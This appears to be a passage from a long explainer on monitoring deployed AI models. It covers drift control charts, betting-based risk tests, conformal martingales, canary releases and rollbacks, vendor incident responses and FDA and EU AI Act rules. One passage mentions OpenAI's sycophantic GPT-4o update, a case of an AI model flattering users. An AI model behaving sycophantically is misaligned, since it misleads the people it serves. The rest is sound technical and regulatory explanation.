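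The chart plots a weighted average of past score vectors and gives an alarm when this average is farther from zero than a set limit. Setting the limit is hard because the fitted model depends on which cases happened to be in the training data. An earlier version of the method, from 2023, set aside part of the data to calculate the limit, and needed far more than 1,000 such cases for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Wu and Apley instead use a nested bootstrap, which lets the operator train the model on all the data. They repeatedly resample the training data and refit the model, and for each refitted model they resample again to imitate future cases. A plain version of this procedure makes the limits too narrow, so they derive a correction.

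Their experiments mainly test how accurate the false-alarm rate is. For the chart's power to detect changes, they rely on the 2023 comparisons, in which it did better than error charts, especially on changes that did not immediately reduce accuracy. In one of their own examples, the chart detected changes in an oscillator's physical parameters even though the simplified neural network only approximated the oscillator.

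The method assumes that the training cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it still needs a stable baseline. It also needs labels and a model with suitable gradients, which excludes random forests and similar tree-based models. An operator who can reach a model only through a supplier's interface cannot compute the scores. The chart responds to any change in the relationship between inputs and labels, including a harmless one. If the model only approximates the true relationship, a new mix of inputs can also move the average score, because the scores average to zero only for the old mix.

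### Testing whether the error rate is unacceptable

A more radical repair is to drop the baseline. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting-based test to check only whether a system's expected loss has exceeded the level its operator will tolerate.

Suppose the online shop tolerates an error rate α of 5%. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true rate is higher. After each labelled case, the gambler's wealth M becomes

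Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × [1 + λ(lossₜ − α)]

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The gambler must choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the case. With λ = 1, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.95 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.95.

If the chance of an error on the next case, given everything that has happened so far, is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(p − α). As long as p never exceeds α, this is at most 1, so no betting strategy can raise the gambler's expected wealth above the original unit.

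Suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of 1/δ, which is 100 if δ is 1%. If the probability of ever reaching 100 is q, the expected wealth on stopping is at least 100q. That expectation cannot exceed 1, so q is at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality. If the shop raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, it has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

The argument does not require p to be constant or the cases to be independent. Customers, right answers and even the model can change every day, and the guarantee holds as long as the chance of error never exceeds 5%. A shop that expands abroad, shortens its returns period and installs three updates needs no new baseline. The test is for an unacceptable chance of error rather than for any change, and only the former requires the shop to act.

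The easiest way to calculate how fast the test works is to add logarithms. A wrong answer adds 0.668 to the logarithm of the wealth, and a right answer subtracts 0.051. If the true error rate is 10%, the average gain per case is 0.1 × 0.668 − 0.9 × 0.051, or about 0.0206. The alarm goes off when the total reaches ln 100, or 4.605, which takes about 220 labelled cases on average. The actual average is slightly higher because the last error usually takes the wealth past 100. At 400 cases a week, that is about four days.

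The size of the bet determines which error rates the test detects quickly.

| True error rate | Average cases to an alarm, λ = 1 | Average cases to an alarm, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or lower | at most a 1% chance of ever giving one | at most a 1% chance of ever giving one |
| 7% | may never give one | about 1,230 |
| 10% | about 220 | about 330 |
| 20% | about 50 | about 95 |

When 7% of answers are wrong, a gambler who bets with λ = 1 has slightly larger losses from the right answers than gains from the wrong ones. Timans and colleagues instead adjust the bet to the system's recent losses. Their gambler bets more when those losses have been clearly above the tolerated level, and nothing when they have been below it.

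A long period of good performance can delay the alarm. If the shop's error rate is exactly 5% for half a year, a gambler with λ = 1 loses nearly everything. If the rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 8,000 cases, or 20 weeks, to recover and reach 100. Timans and colleagues derive this kind of delay for their method and reduce it by basing the bets on a sliding window of recent cases.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains another remedy, the e-detector. It starts a new bet of one unit at every case and adds up the wealth of all the bets, so one bet always starts with its full unit when the trouble begins. In exchange, the operator gets a weaker guarantee. With an alarm level of A, the average wait for a false alarm is at least A cases. To match the p-chart's one false alarm in eight years, the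 shop would set A at about 166,000. The e-detector would then take at most about 600 cases on average to detect a doubling of the error rate, however long the system had worked well.

A false-alarm guarantee that covers every look at the data is useful in practice. Li compared three ways of monitoring an AI judge on streams in which nothing changed. Rerunning a test with a 5% error rate after each new observation, a common practice, gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A betting test gave one on 3%. A relative of the CUSUM chart, tuned on separate data to limit false alarms, detected a real update to the judge in 8% of runs on the first dataset, compared with 97% for the betting test.

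### Three experiments and three requirements

Timans and colleagues tested their method on three streams, with a tolerated loss of 10% and at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. In the first, a classifier of everyday objects received a growing share of house-number photographs, which it should have flagged as outliers. In the second, a model trained on 11 years of satellite images classified buildings and land use in images from the next five years. Its error rate fell slightly, then rose steeply. The third stream contained about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor was wearing out, and the model was trained only on recordings of the healthy state.

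Each experiment ran 50 times. Comparing the average loss so far with the tolerated level gave too many false alarms. The betting methods kept their guarantee but were slower, and the version derived above followed the true risk most closely. These are good tests of the method under real change, but the correct answer arrived immediately after every prediction, which is rare in medicine and many other uses.

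The test therefore still depends on labels, so if the right answers take 90 days to arrive, the evidence is delayed by 90 days too. It also depends on reviewers recognising wrong answers. If they notice only half of them, a true error rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the test has at most a 1% chance of ever giving an alarm.

The operator must also choose the loss, which can be an advantage. In the earlier example of a general-purpose assistant, the total failure rate stayed at 2.4% while failures in personal advice nearly tripled. Suppose the company assigns a loss of 1 to a failure in advice and 0.05 to a routine failure, in line with the assumption that bad advice does 20 times as much harm. The expected loss then rises from 0.6% to 1.45%. With a tolerated level of 1% and a well-chosen bet, the test would detect this rise after about 4,900 random cases, or 12 weeks at 400 a week. However,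 the company can't assign a weight to a kind of harm it hasn't anticipated.

Finally, the scored cases must represent the cases that matter. The overall average can hide a small group's failures, as it does on a p-chart, and the guarantee does not cover cases that reviewers never sample.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that the error rate is acceptable either, because the test may have had too few cases. An operator who wants that proof can reverse the bet, multiplying the wealth by 1 + λ(α − loss) so that it grows when errors are rare. Timans and colleagues explain that the operator can rely on a successful result indefinitely only if the distribution of cases does not change. The operator therefore has to assume stability to promise that a system will stay acceptable, though not to detect that it has become unacceptable.

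### Making a few labels go further

Some researchers try to reduce the need for labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model guess the missing labels and use a few true ones to correct it. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

(rate by guessed labels, all unlabelled cases) + (true rate − rate by guessed labels, labelled cases)

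For example, an AI judge might mark 6% of 10,000 answers as wrong. On a separate 400 answers that people also score, the judge marks 6.5% as wrong and people mark 8.5%. Adding that 2-point difference to the original 6% gives an estimate of 8%. If the judge and the people disagree on 3% of answers, this estimate is about as precise as having people score 920 answers. If they disagree on 10%, the simple formula is less precise than using the 400 human scores alone, so Zhang and colleagues adjust how much weight the judge's scores get.

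New human labels correct the judge in every round, so a change in the judge does not bias the estimate. The method assumes that people score a random sample of the current cases. In tests on image recognition, language-model answers and a telecommunications task, it was faster and more accurate than both methods that used only true labels and methods that used none.

Zhang and colleagues base their alarm on the average risk since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a late decline. If a system's error rate is 5% for a year and then rises to 10%, its average since launch takes another 13 weeks to reach 6%. The monitor must then collect enough evidence that the true average has passed 6% before it raises an alarm.

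### Adapting to harmless changes

Conformal martingales combine betting with a comparison to past cases. The operator gives each case a strangeness score, such as the distance between the prediction and the outcome. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a gambler cannot expect to profit by betting on them. If new cases become stranger, small p-values become common, and a gambler who bets on small p-values gains wealth.

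An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm for any departure from exchangeability, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to past cases whose inputs resemble the current ones. A separate martingale monitors the inputs alone, and when it starts to grow, the method begins adjusting the weights.

A simulation of how the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, varies with age illustrates the method. When patients became somewhat younger, the method adapted without raising an alarm. When they became much older than those in the training data, it raised an alarm because too few past cases resembled them. It also raised an alarm when the risk rose among children but the mix of ages stayed the same. Because the bet on inputs had won nothing, the operator could infer that the relationship between age and risk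 had changed.

This improves on a single error chart because the pattern of alarms helps identify the cause. It still requires outcomes, and weights that correctly describe the shift in inputs. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of their theory omitted a key assumption, which they have since added. Weighted methods can keep their prediction ranges accurate by widening them, so there may be no alarm even when the ranges become too wide to be useful.

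The weights can also be wrong because the data are faulty. In the music-streaming example, Leest and colleagues tested a method that makes the opposite assumption to importance weighting, that the recorded inputs have changed but the customers have not. Its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.05 when a database join had failed, but by 0.41 when customers' behaviour had changed. When both happened at once, it was off by 0.36, importance weighting by 0.11, and an estimate that assumed nothing had changed by 0.06.

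### Monitoring what a language model writes

Text has no obvious quantity to chart. A monitor that tracks only politeness misses a change in accuracy, and one that tracks every feature at once is slow to detect a change in any of them. Zhou and colleagues use a betting-based test that learns what to bet on. At each step, a program analyzes the texts so far, infers what may have changed, and proposes a measure that should now be higher. The bet's payoff depends on the measure's value for the next text minus its average in a calibration set from before monitoring began. The guarantee against false alarms is exact only for very large calibration sets, but in their experiments 30 texts were enough.

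The first test of the method used restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambience was raised from 52% to 88%. The fastest realistic monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions and soon found the right one. A fixed monitor given the topic in advance was much slower because it measured similarity to a few sample sentences about ambience, which poorly matched how reviewers wrote.

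The researchers then tested the monitors on real notes from 60 days before and after a known update to an AI scribe's model. The scribe had drafted the notes for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, and the data included the doctors' edits. All the adaptive monitors detected the change faster than the fixed ones. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure notes or remove irrelevant material, and many told the researchers that the notes had improved.

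So the alarm was correct, even though the change was an improvement. Zhou and colleagues test for any change from a fixed starting distribution. Their method helps an operator find out what an unannounced update has done, but someone still has to decide whether the result is better or worse. The same applies to tools that repeatedly query a supplier's model to check whether it has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares the distribution of a model's answers over time, and found large differences in stability between companies offering nominally the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether the model's parameters are unchanged, using few queries to keep the cost low. Neither method needs labels, and the shop could use either one to decide when to start checking its answers again.

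Systems that learn continuously are harder to monitor in this way. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another as the correct answers to some questions changed. Charts with fixed limits repeatedly gave alarms for this useful learning, while charts with rolling limits avoided those alarms but missed slow, harmful changes. The shop faced the same dilemma with its baseline. Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM chart with a rolling baseline also misses slow changes.

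One conjecture is that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. A test that compares risk with a fixed tolerated level avoids part of this problem because that level does not move with the data. Such a test can accept learning that keeps errors rare and still detect a slow decline, but only if the labels record the harm.

### Dolin and colleagues' proposal for health care

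In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should adopt formal tests of this kind. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians often check performance by hand and only occasionally, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

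Their proposal separates two hypotheses that a control chart tends to merge. One is that the data have the same distribution as before. The other is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerated amount τ, which clinicians set according to what matters for patients. The difference matters in large samples. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, and the hospital has 100,000 labelled cases from each period. The drop is nearly four standard errors, so a test for any change would almost certainly detect it. If τ is three percentage points, the test for unacceptable performance would correctly raise no alarm.

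Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a shift in the data first, testing for a fall in performance only if there is a shift, and then looking for the patients it affects. This order requires fewer labels if the first test uses only inputs, but such a test cannot reliably detect a change in the right answers, and their separate test for that change needs labels. The sequence also loses power at each step. If the first test detects 70% of harmful shifts and the second detects 80% of those that reach it, the hospital finds only 56%.

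The paper's tests assume that cases within each period are independent and come from one distribution, but they do not assume this across periods. This requires much less stability than a permanent baseline does, and a hospital can make the assumption more plausible by choosing short periods, although each period will then contain fewer cases. The paper does not cover language models, on the grounds that monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler predictive models.

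There is little evidence from everyday use for any of these methods. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic research, including vendors' own claims. Only experience in live systems can establish how often a test gives a true alarm in time to prevent harm, because the mathematical guarantees cover the rate of false alarms.

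## Controlling the change instead of detecting it

Control charts and betting tests are ways to detect a change after it has happened. An operator who decides when a change happens doesn't have to detect it, and can arrange the release so that its effects are easy to measure and undo. Software companies often start by pinning a version, which means asking the supplier for one dated model instead of whichever is newest. To move to a new version, they first give it to a small share of users, called a canary group, and compare it with the old one. They may leave it there for a set time, known as a soak period, so that slow faults have time to appear. If the results are good, they widen the release in stages. If not, they roll back, returning everyone to the old version.

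### Why a concurrent comparison needs no stable past

Suppose the online shop assigns its customers at random to the old or the new version during the same week. The difference between the two expected error rates is

dₜ = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · [new eₜ(x) − old eₜ(x)]

Both versions receive the same mix of questions, Pₜ(x), and the same reviewers score both versions' answers against the same right answers. The formula uses no data from before week t, so the shop needs no baseline. Comparing this week's new version with last month's old one would mix the effect of the update with the effects of everything else that had changed in between.

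| What has happened | Old version, last month | Old version, this week | New version, this week | Before-and-after difference | Concurrent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is worse | 5% | 5% | 7% | +2 points | +2 points |
| The new version is better, but questions are harder | 5% | 9% | 8% | +3 points | −1 point |
| The returns period has changed | 5% | 9% | 9% | +4 points | 0 |
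| Reviewers have become stricter | 5% | 6% | 6% | +1 point | 0 |

When questions become harder, a before-and-after comparison would lead the shop to withdraw an improvement. But when the returns period changes, both versions give customers the same outdated answer, so the concurrent comparison does not reveal that errors have nearly doubled, even if the release process is run perfectly.

The shop can use the old version to separate the two sources of change:

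new now − old then = (new now − old now) + (old now − old then)

With the harder questions, this gives 3 = −1 + 4. The update lowered the error rate by one point, and everything else raised it by four. To keep making this calculation, the shop has to leave a small share of customers on the old version, which it can't do once the supplier withdraws that version. The last term also compares the present with the past, so it needs a baseline and has all the problems that baselines have.

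Deming's distinction between describing a batch and predicting a process applies to comparisons too, because even a sound comparison describes only the customers who took part in it. Suppose the new version makes two fewer errors per hundred questions about domestic orders and six more per hundred about foreign ones. If 10% of questions concern foreign orders, the new version lowers the total error rate by 1.2 percentage points. If the shop expands abroad and that share reaches 40%, the same version raises the error rate by 1.2 points.

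Users' habits also affect a comparison between the old and new versions. In the first days, the comparison measures people who are still used to the old version and haven't adapted to the new one. This adaptation can matter a lot: Jahani and colleagues found that about half of the gain from a better image model came from people changing their prompts. A comparison that runs for months includes this adaptation, but by then people who were poorly served by one version may have left, making the two groups different.

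### What a canary group can detect

For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from p₁ to p₂, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the shop needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

scored answers from each version. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 from each, and a rise from 5% to 7% about 2,200. At 400 scored answers a week, split evenly, the shop would need a little over two weeks for the larger rise and 11 weeks for the smaller one. If staff want to check the results every day, they need one of the sequential tests that allow for repeated looks.

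A small canary group limits the harm without slowing detection, as long as reviewers can still find enough answers to score. For example, if a service handles a million requests a day and reviewers score 200 answers from each version daily, they would need about 11 days to detect an update that raises the failure rate from 5% to 7%. Detection would take equally long whether the new version received half of the requests or 1%, but the extra failures in that time would fall from about 110,000 to about 2,200.

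A canary release can miss rare failures. If a company checks 10,000 canary requests and finds no serious failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which could mean up to 300 serious failures a day at full release. Eleven days of soaking at the same rate, with no serious failures found, would lower that limit to about 27 a day, if the company could check every answer and recognise every failure. The soak period also has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. A few minutes of testing cannot reveal a bug that affects only sessions left idle for an hour, and a hospital that judges a model by 90-day outcomes would have to wait at least 90 days.

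### Tampering and retraining

A rollback or a retrained model also changes the process, and an operator who makes such changes in response to ordinary variation can increase that variation. Deming called this tampering, and Western Electric had met the same problem on its production lines. When the operator in the earlier example corrected every deviation of the machine, each correction offset an error that was not going to recur, and so introduced a new one. Each result therefore deviated by eₜ − eₜ₋₁, which doubled the variance from σ² to 2σ².

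This result holds only if the process is stable. In the integrated moving average model that Box and Luceño used for drifting processes, part of each shock persists, and the shocks accumulate unless the operator corrects for them. The table compares a stable process with a drifting one in which half of each shock persists (θ = 0.5).

| Correction after each result | Variance, stable process | Variance, drifting process |
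|---|---|---|
| None | σ² | grows without limit |
| Half the deviation | 1.33σ² | σ² |
| The whole deviation | 2σ² | 1.25σ² |

Correcting half of each deviation is the best possible policy for the drifting process, but it is tampering when applied to the stable one. An operator of an AI system therefore needs some idea of whether the changes last before applying Deming's warning against tampering.

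Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 10% of patients will be readmitted, and the hospital discharges 400 patients a month. If the true risk is constant, the monthly rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Resetting the average prediction each month to match the previous month's rate then raises the standard deviation of the forecast errors from 1.5 to 2.1 points. But if the true risk moves to 14% and stays there, resetting the prediction removes a four-point error.

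More generally, leaving the model alone gives a mean squared error of σ² + b², where b is the lasting error in its predictions. Resetting it to the average of the last m months gives σ² + σ²/m, if all those months come from after the change. Resetting is therefore worthwhile when b is greater than σ/√m. The lasting error must exceed 1.5 points with one month of data, but only 0.5 with nine. Waiting for more data makes smaller corrections worthwhile, but the hospital uses a worse model in the meantime.

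Retraining only after a three-sigma alarm prevents most tampering, because false alarms are rare on a well-made chart, but retraining may still be the wrong response. If the correct answers have changed, the team should retrain the model on the new ones. If a database join has failed, the team should repair the database. If doctors have prevented the events that the model predicted, retraining can make a good model dangerous. In the last two cases, automatic retraining also discards the team's baseline without any benefit.

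Concurrent comparison offers some protection against false alarms. The team can retrain after every alarm but release the new model only if it does better than the current one on the same traffic. After a false alarm, the new model will usually show no gain, so the team keeps the current one. This protection fails when treatment has distorted the outcomes, because the comparison would use the same distorted labels.

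### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI revised its release process, which already included A/B tests. The safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI had used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It made such behaviour grounds for stopping a release, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try a version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small. Anyone who keeps a control chart of a product built on the model can use such announcements to tell when the old baseline ends.

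Anthropic, too, was already sending changes to small canary groups before its first incident, in August 2025. Three bugs got through because its evaluations were too noisy to detect the damage. Anthropic then promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and to run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

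The 2025 incident also shows that repairs can be slow. Anthropic's routing fix of September 4 did not reach all of its own platforms and Google Cloud until September 16. It reversed the faulty token-selection code for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12, after noticing matching complaints from users. It could not reproduce that fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. Returning to code with a known record is much less risky than writing new code in response to noise, even if acting without a confirmed fault might look like tampering.

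All of these promises were made within weeks of the incidents, so the documents that contain them were written too early to show whether they worked. The closest thing to a test came the following spring, when three changes to Claude Code lowered its quality and Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its staff's own use of the product. The promised improvements had therefore not been enough, but this was an imperfect test because they were aimed at server faults and the new faults were in the harness.

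Anthropic then extended its controls to the harness. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations, for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Any change that might make the product less intelligent will get a soak period and a gradual rollout. More employees will use the same build as the public, because an internal experiment had helped to hide one of the bugs. Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on that bug retrospectively. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic does not report how many false warnings the reviewer gives.

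### What other organisations do

Most organisations that use AI have far less control over releases than its developers do. To identify the obstacles they face, Rao and colleagues held three workshops for NIST in April and May 2025, attended by 33, 26 and 157 people, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme. This method is good for collecting problems, but it can't establish how common each one is. The organisers also did not record the sessions, so they worked from notes.

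Participants wanted to know how to set a baseline, how far performance should depart from it before someone acts, and how to tell when a model has become stale. Several lacked reliable correct answers to score models against. The report also cites Dolin and colleagues on this last problem, so the two sources are not fully independent evidence. Rapid vendor releases made monitoring harder because new features arrived before anyone had worked out how to monitor them. Some participants did not know what their organisation would do after detecting an anomaly.

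One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. Part of the answer, from the calculation for the drifting process, is that correcting half of each deviation leaves only the newest shock visible, so the output looks stable while the underlying process keeps moving. A chart of the corrections would show the drift. For an AI system, that means recording every retraining and prompt edit and tracking how far they have moved the system from its launch version.

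For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024 about how they monitored their AI tools. Ten were not yet monitoring them, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. The most common method was to review old cases by hand and compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports. Only one participant used software to extract diagnoses from the reports automatically, and statistical monitoring was rare.

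The main obstacle was time. Some hospitals had tried a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but one radiologist objected that people tend to click on the errors and not on the normal results. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and radiologists press the button for 80% of its errors and 10% of its correct results. About 30% of the presses will be disagreements. If busy radiologists later press it for only 5% of correct results, that share rises to 46%, although the AI has not changed.

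Chow and colleagues chose participants with an interest in AI, and the interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company, already knew nine of them. So radiologists in general probably monitor less than this group did. Participants proposed a form of change control in which any new hardware or software would prompt a new check of the AI's performance. A new scanner would trigger this check, but a gradual change in the patients would not.

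### Changes that regulators approve in advance

If regulators approve a medical AI system as one fixed model, its manufacturer may keep an outdated version on the market to avoid a new application. Allowing free updates would soon make the product different from the one covered by the evidence for its approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes its intended modifications, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

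For example, the maker of a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it once a year on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least as many cases as the current one on a protected set of test images. With this plan, the maker can respond to a change in inputs that it foresaw. The FDA's guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

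The FDA first issued the final guidance in December 2024, after a draft in April 2023, and reissued it in August 2025. It covers devices on all three of the agency's main routes to market, from those that resemble existing devices to those that need full approval. The guidance is only advice, and the law firm Knobbe quotes the agency's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The plan also governs only what the manufacturer does to the device, so it does not cover changes in use, such as doctors starting to use the detector on sicker patients.

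The European Union's AI Act treats planned changes in a similar way. Under *Article 43.4*, as reprinted by myctrl.tools, a high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128*, such modifications include a change of operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and a change in the system's intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after release does not need reassessment for changes that its provider set out in advance and that were included in the original assessment.

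The Act also requires providers to monitor for changes they did not plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses these data to check whether the system still complies with the Act, and must set out its method in a monitoring plan. The article does not prescribe control charts or any other statistical method. A provider could satisfy the wording with a weak chart, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on how authorities interpret it.

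Little of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 72 itself, but that article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify those systems were also postponed, so the article's duties appear to be on hold too. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, instead of the compulsory template planned in the original Act.

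Systems already on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Union also lets a provider keep selling new copies of an older system as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore launch a hiring model in 2027, leave it unchanged, and sell it for years without the Act's monitoring duties, while applicants, jobs and what counts as a good application change.
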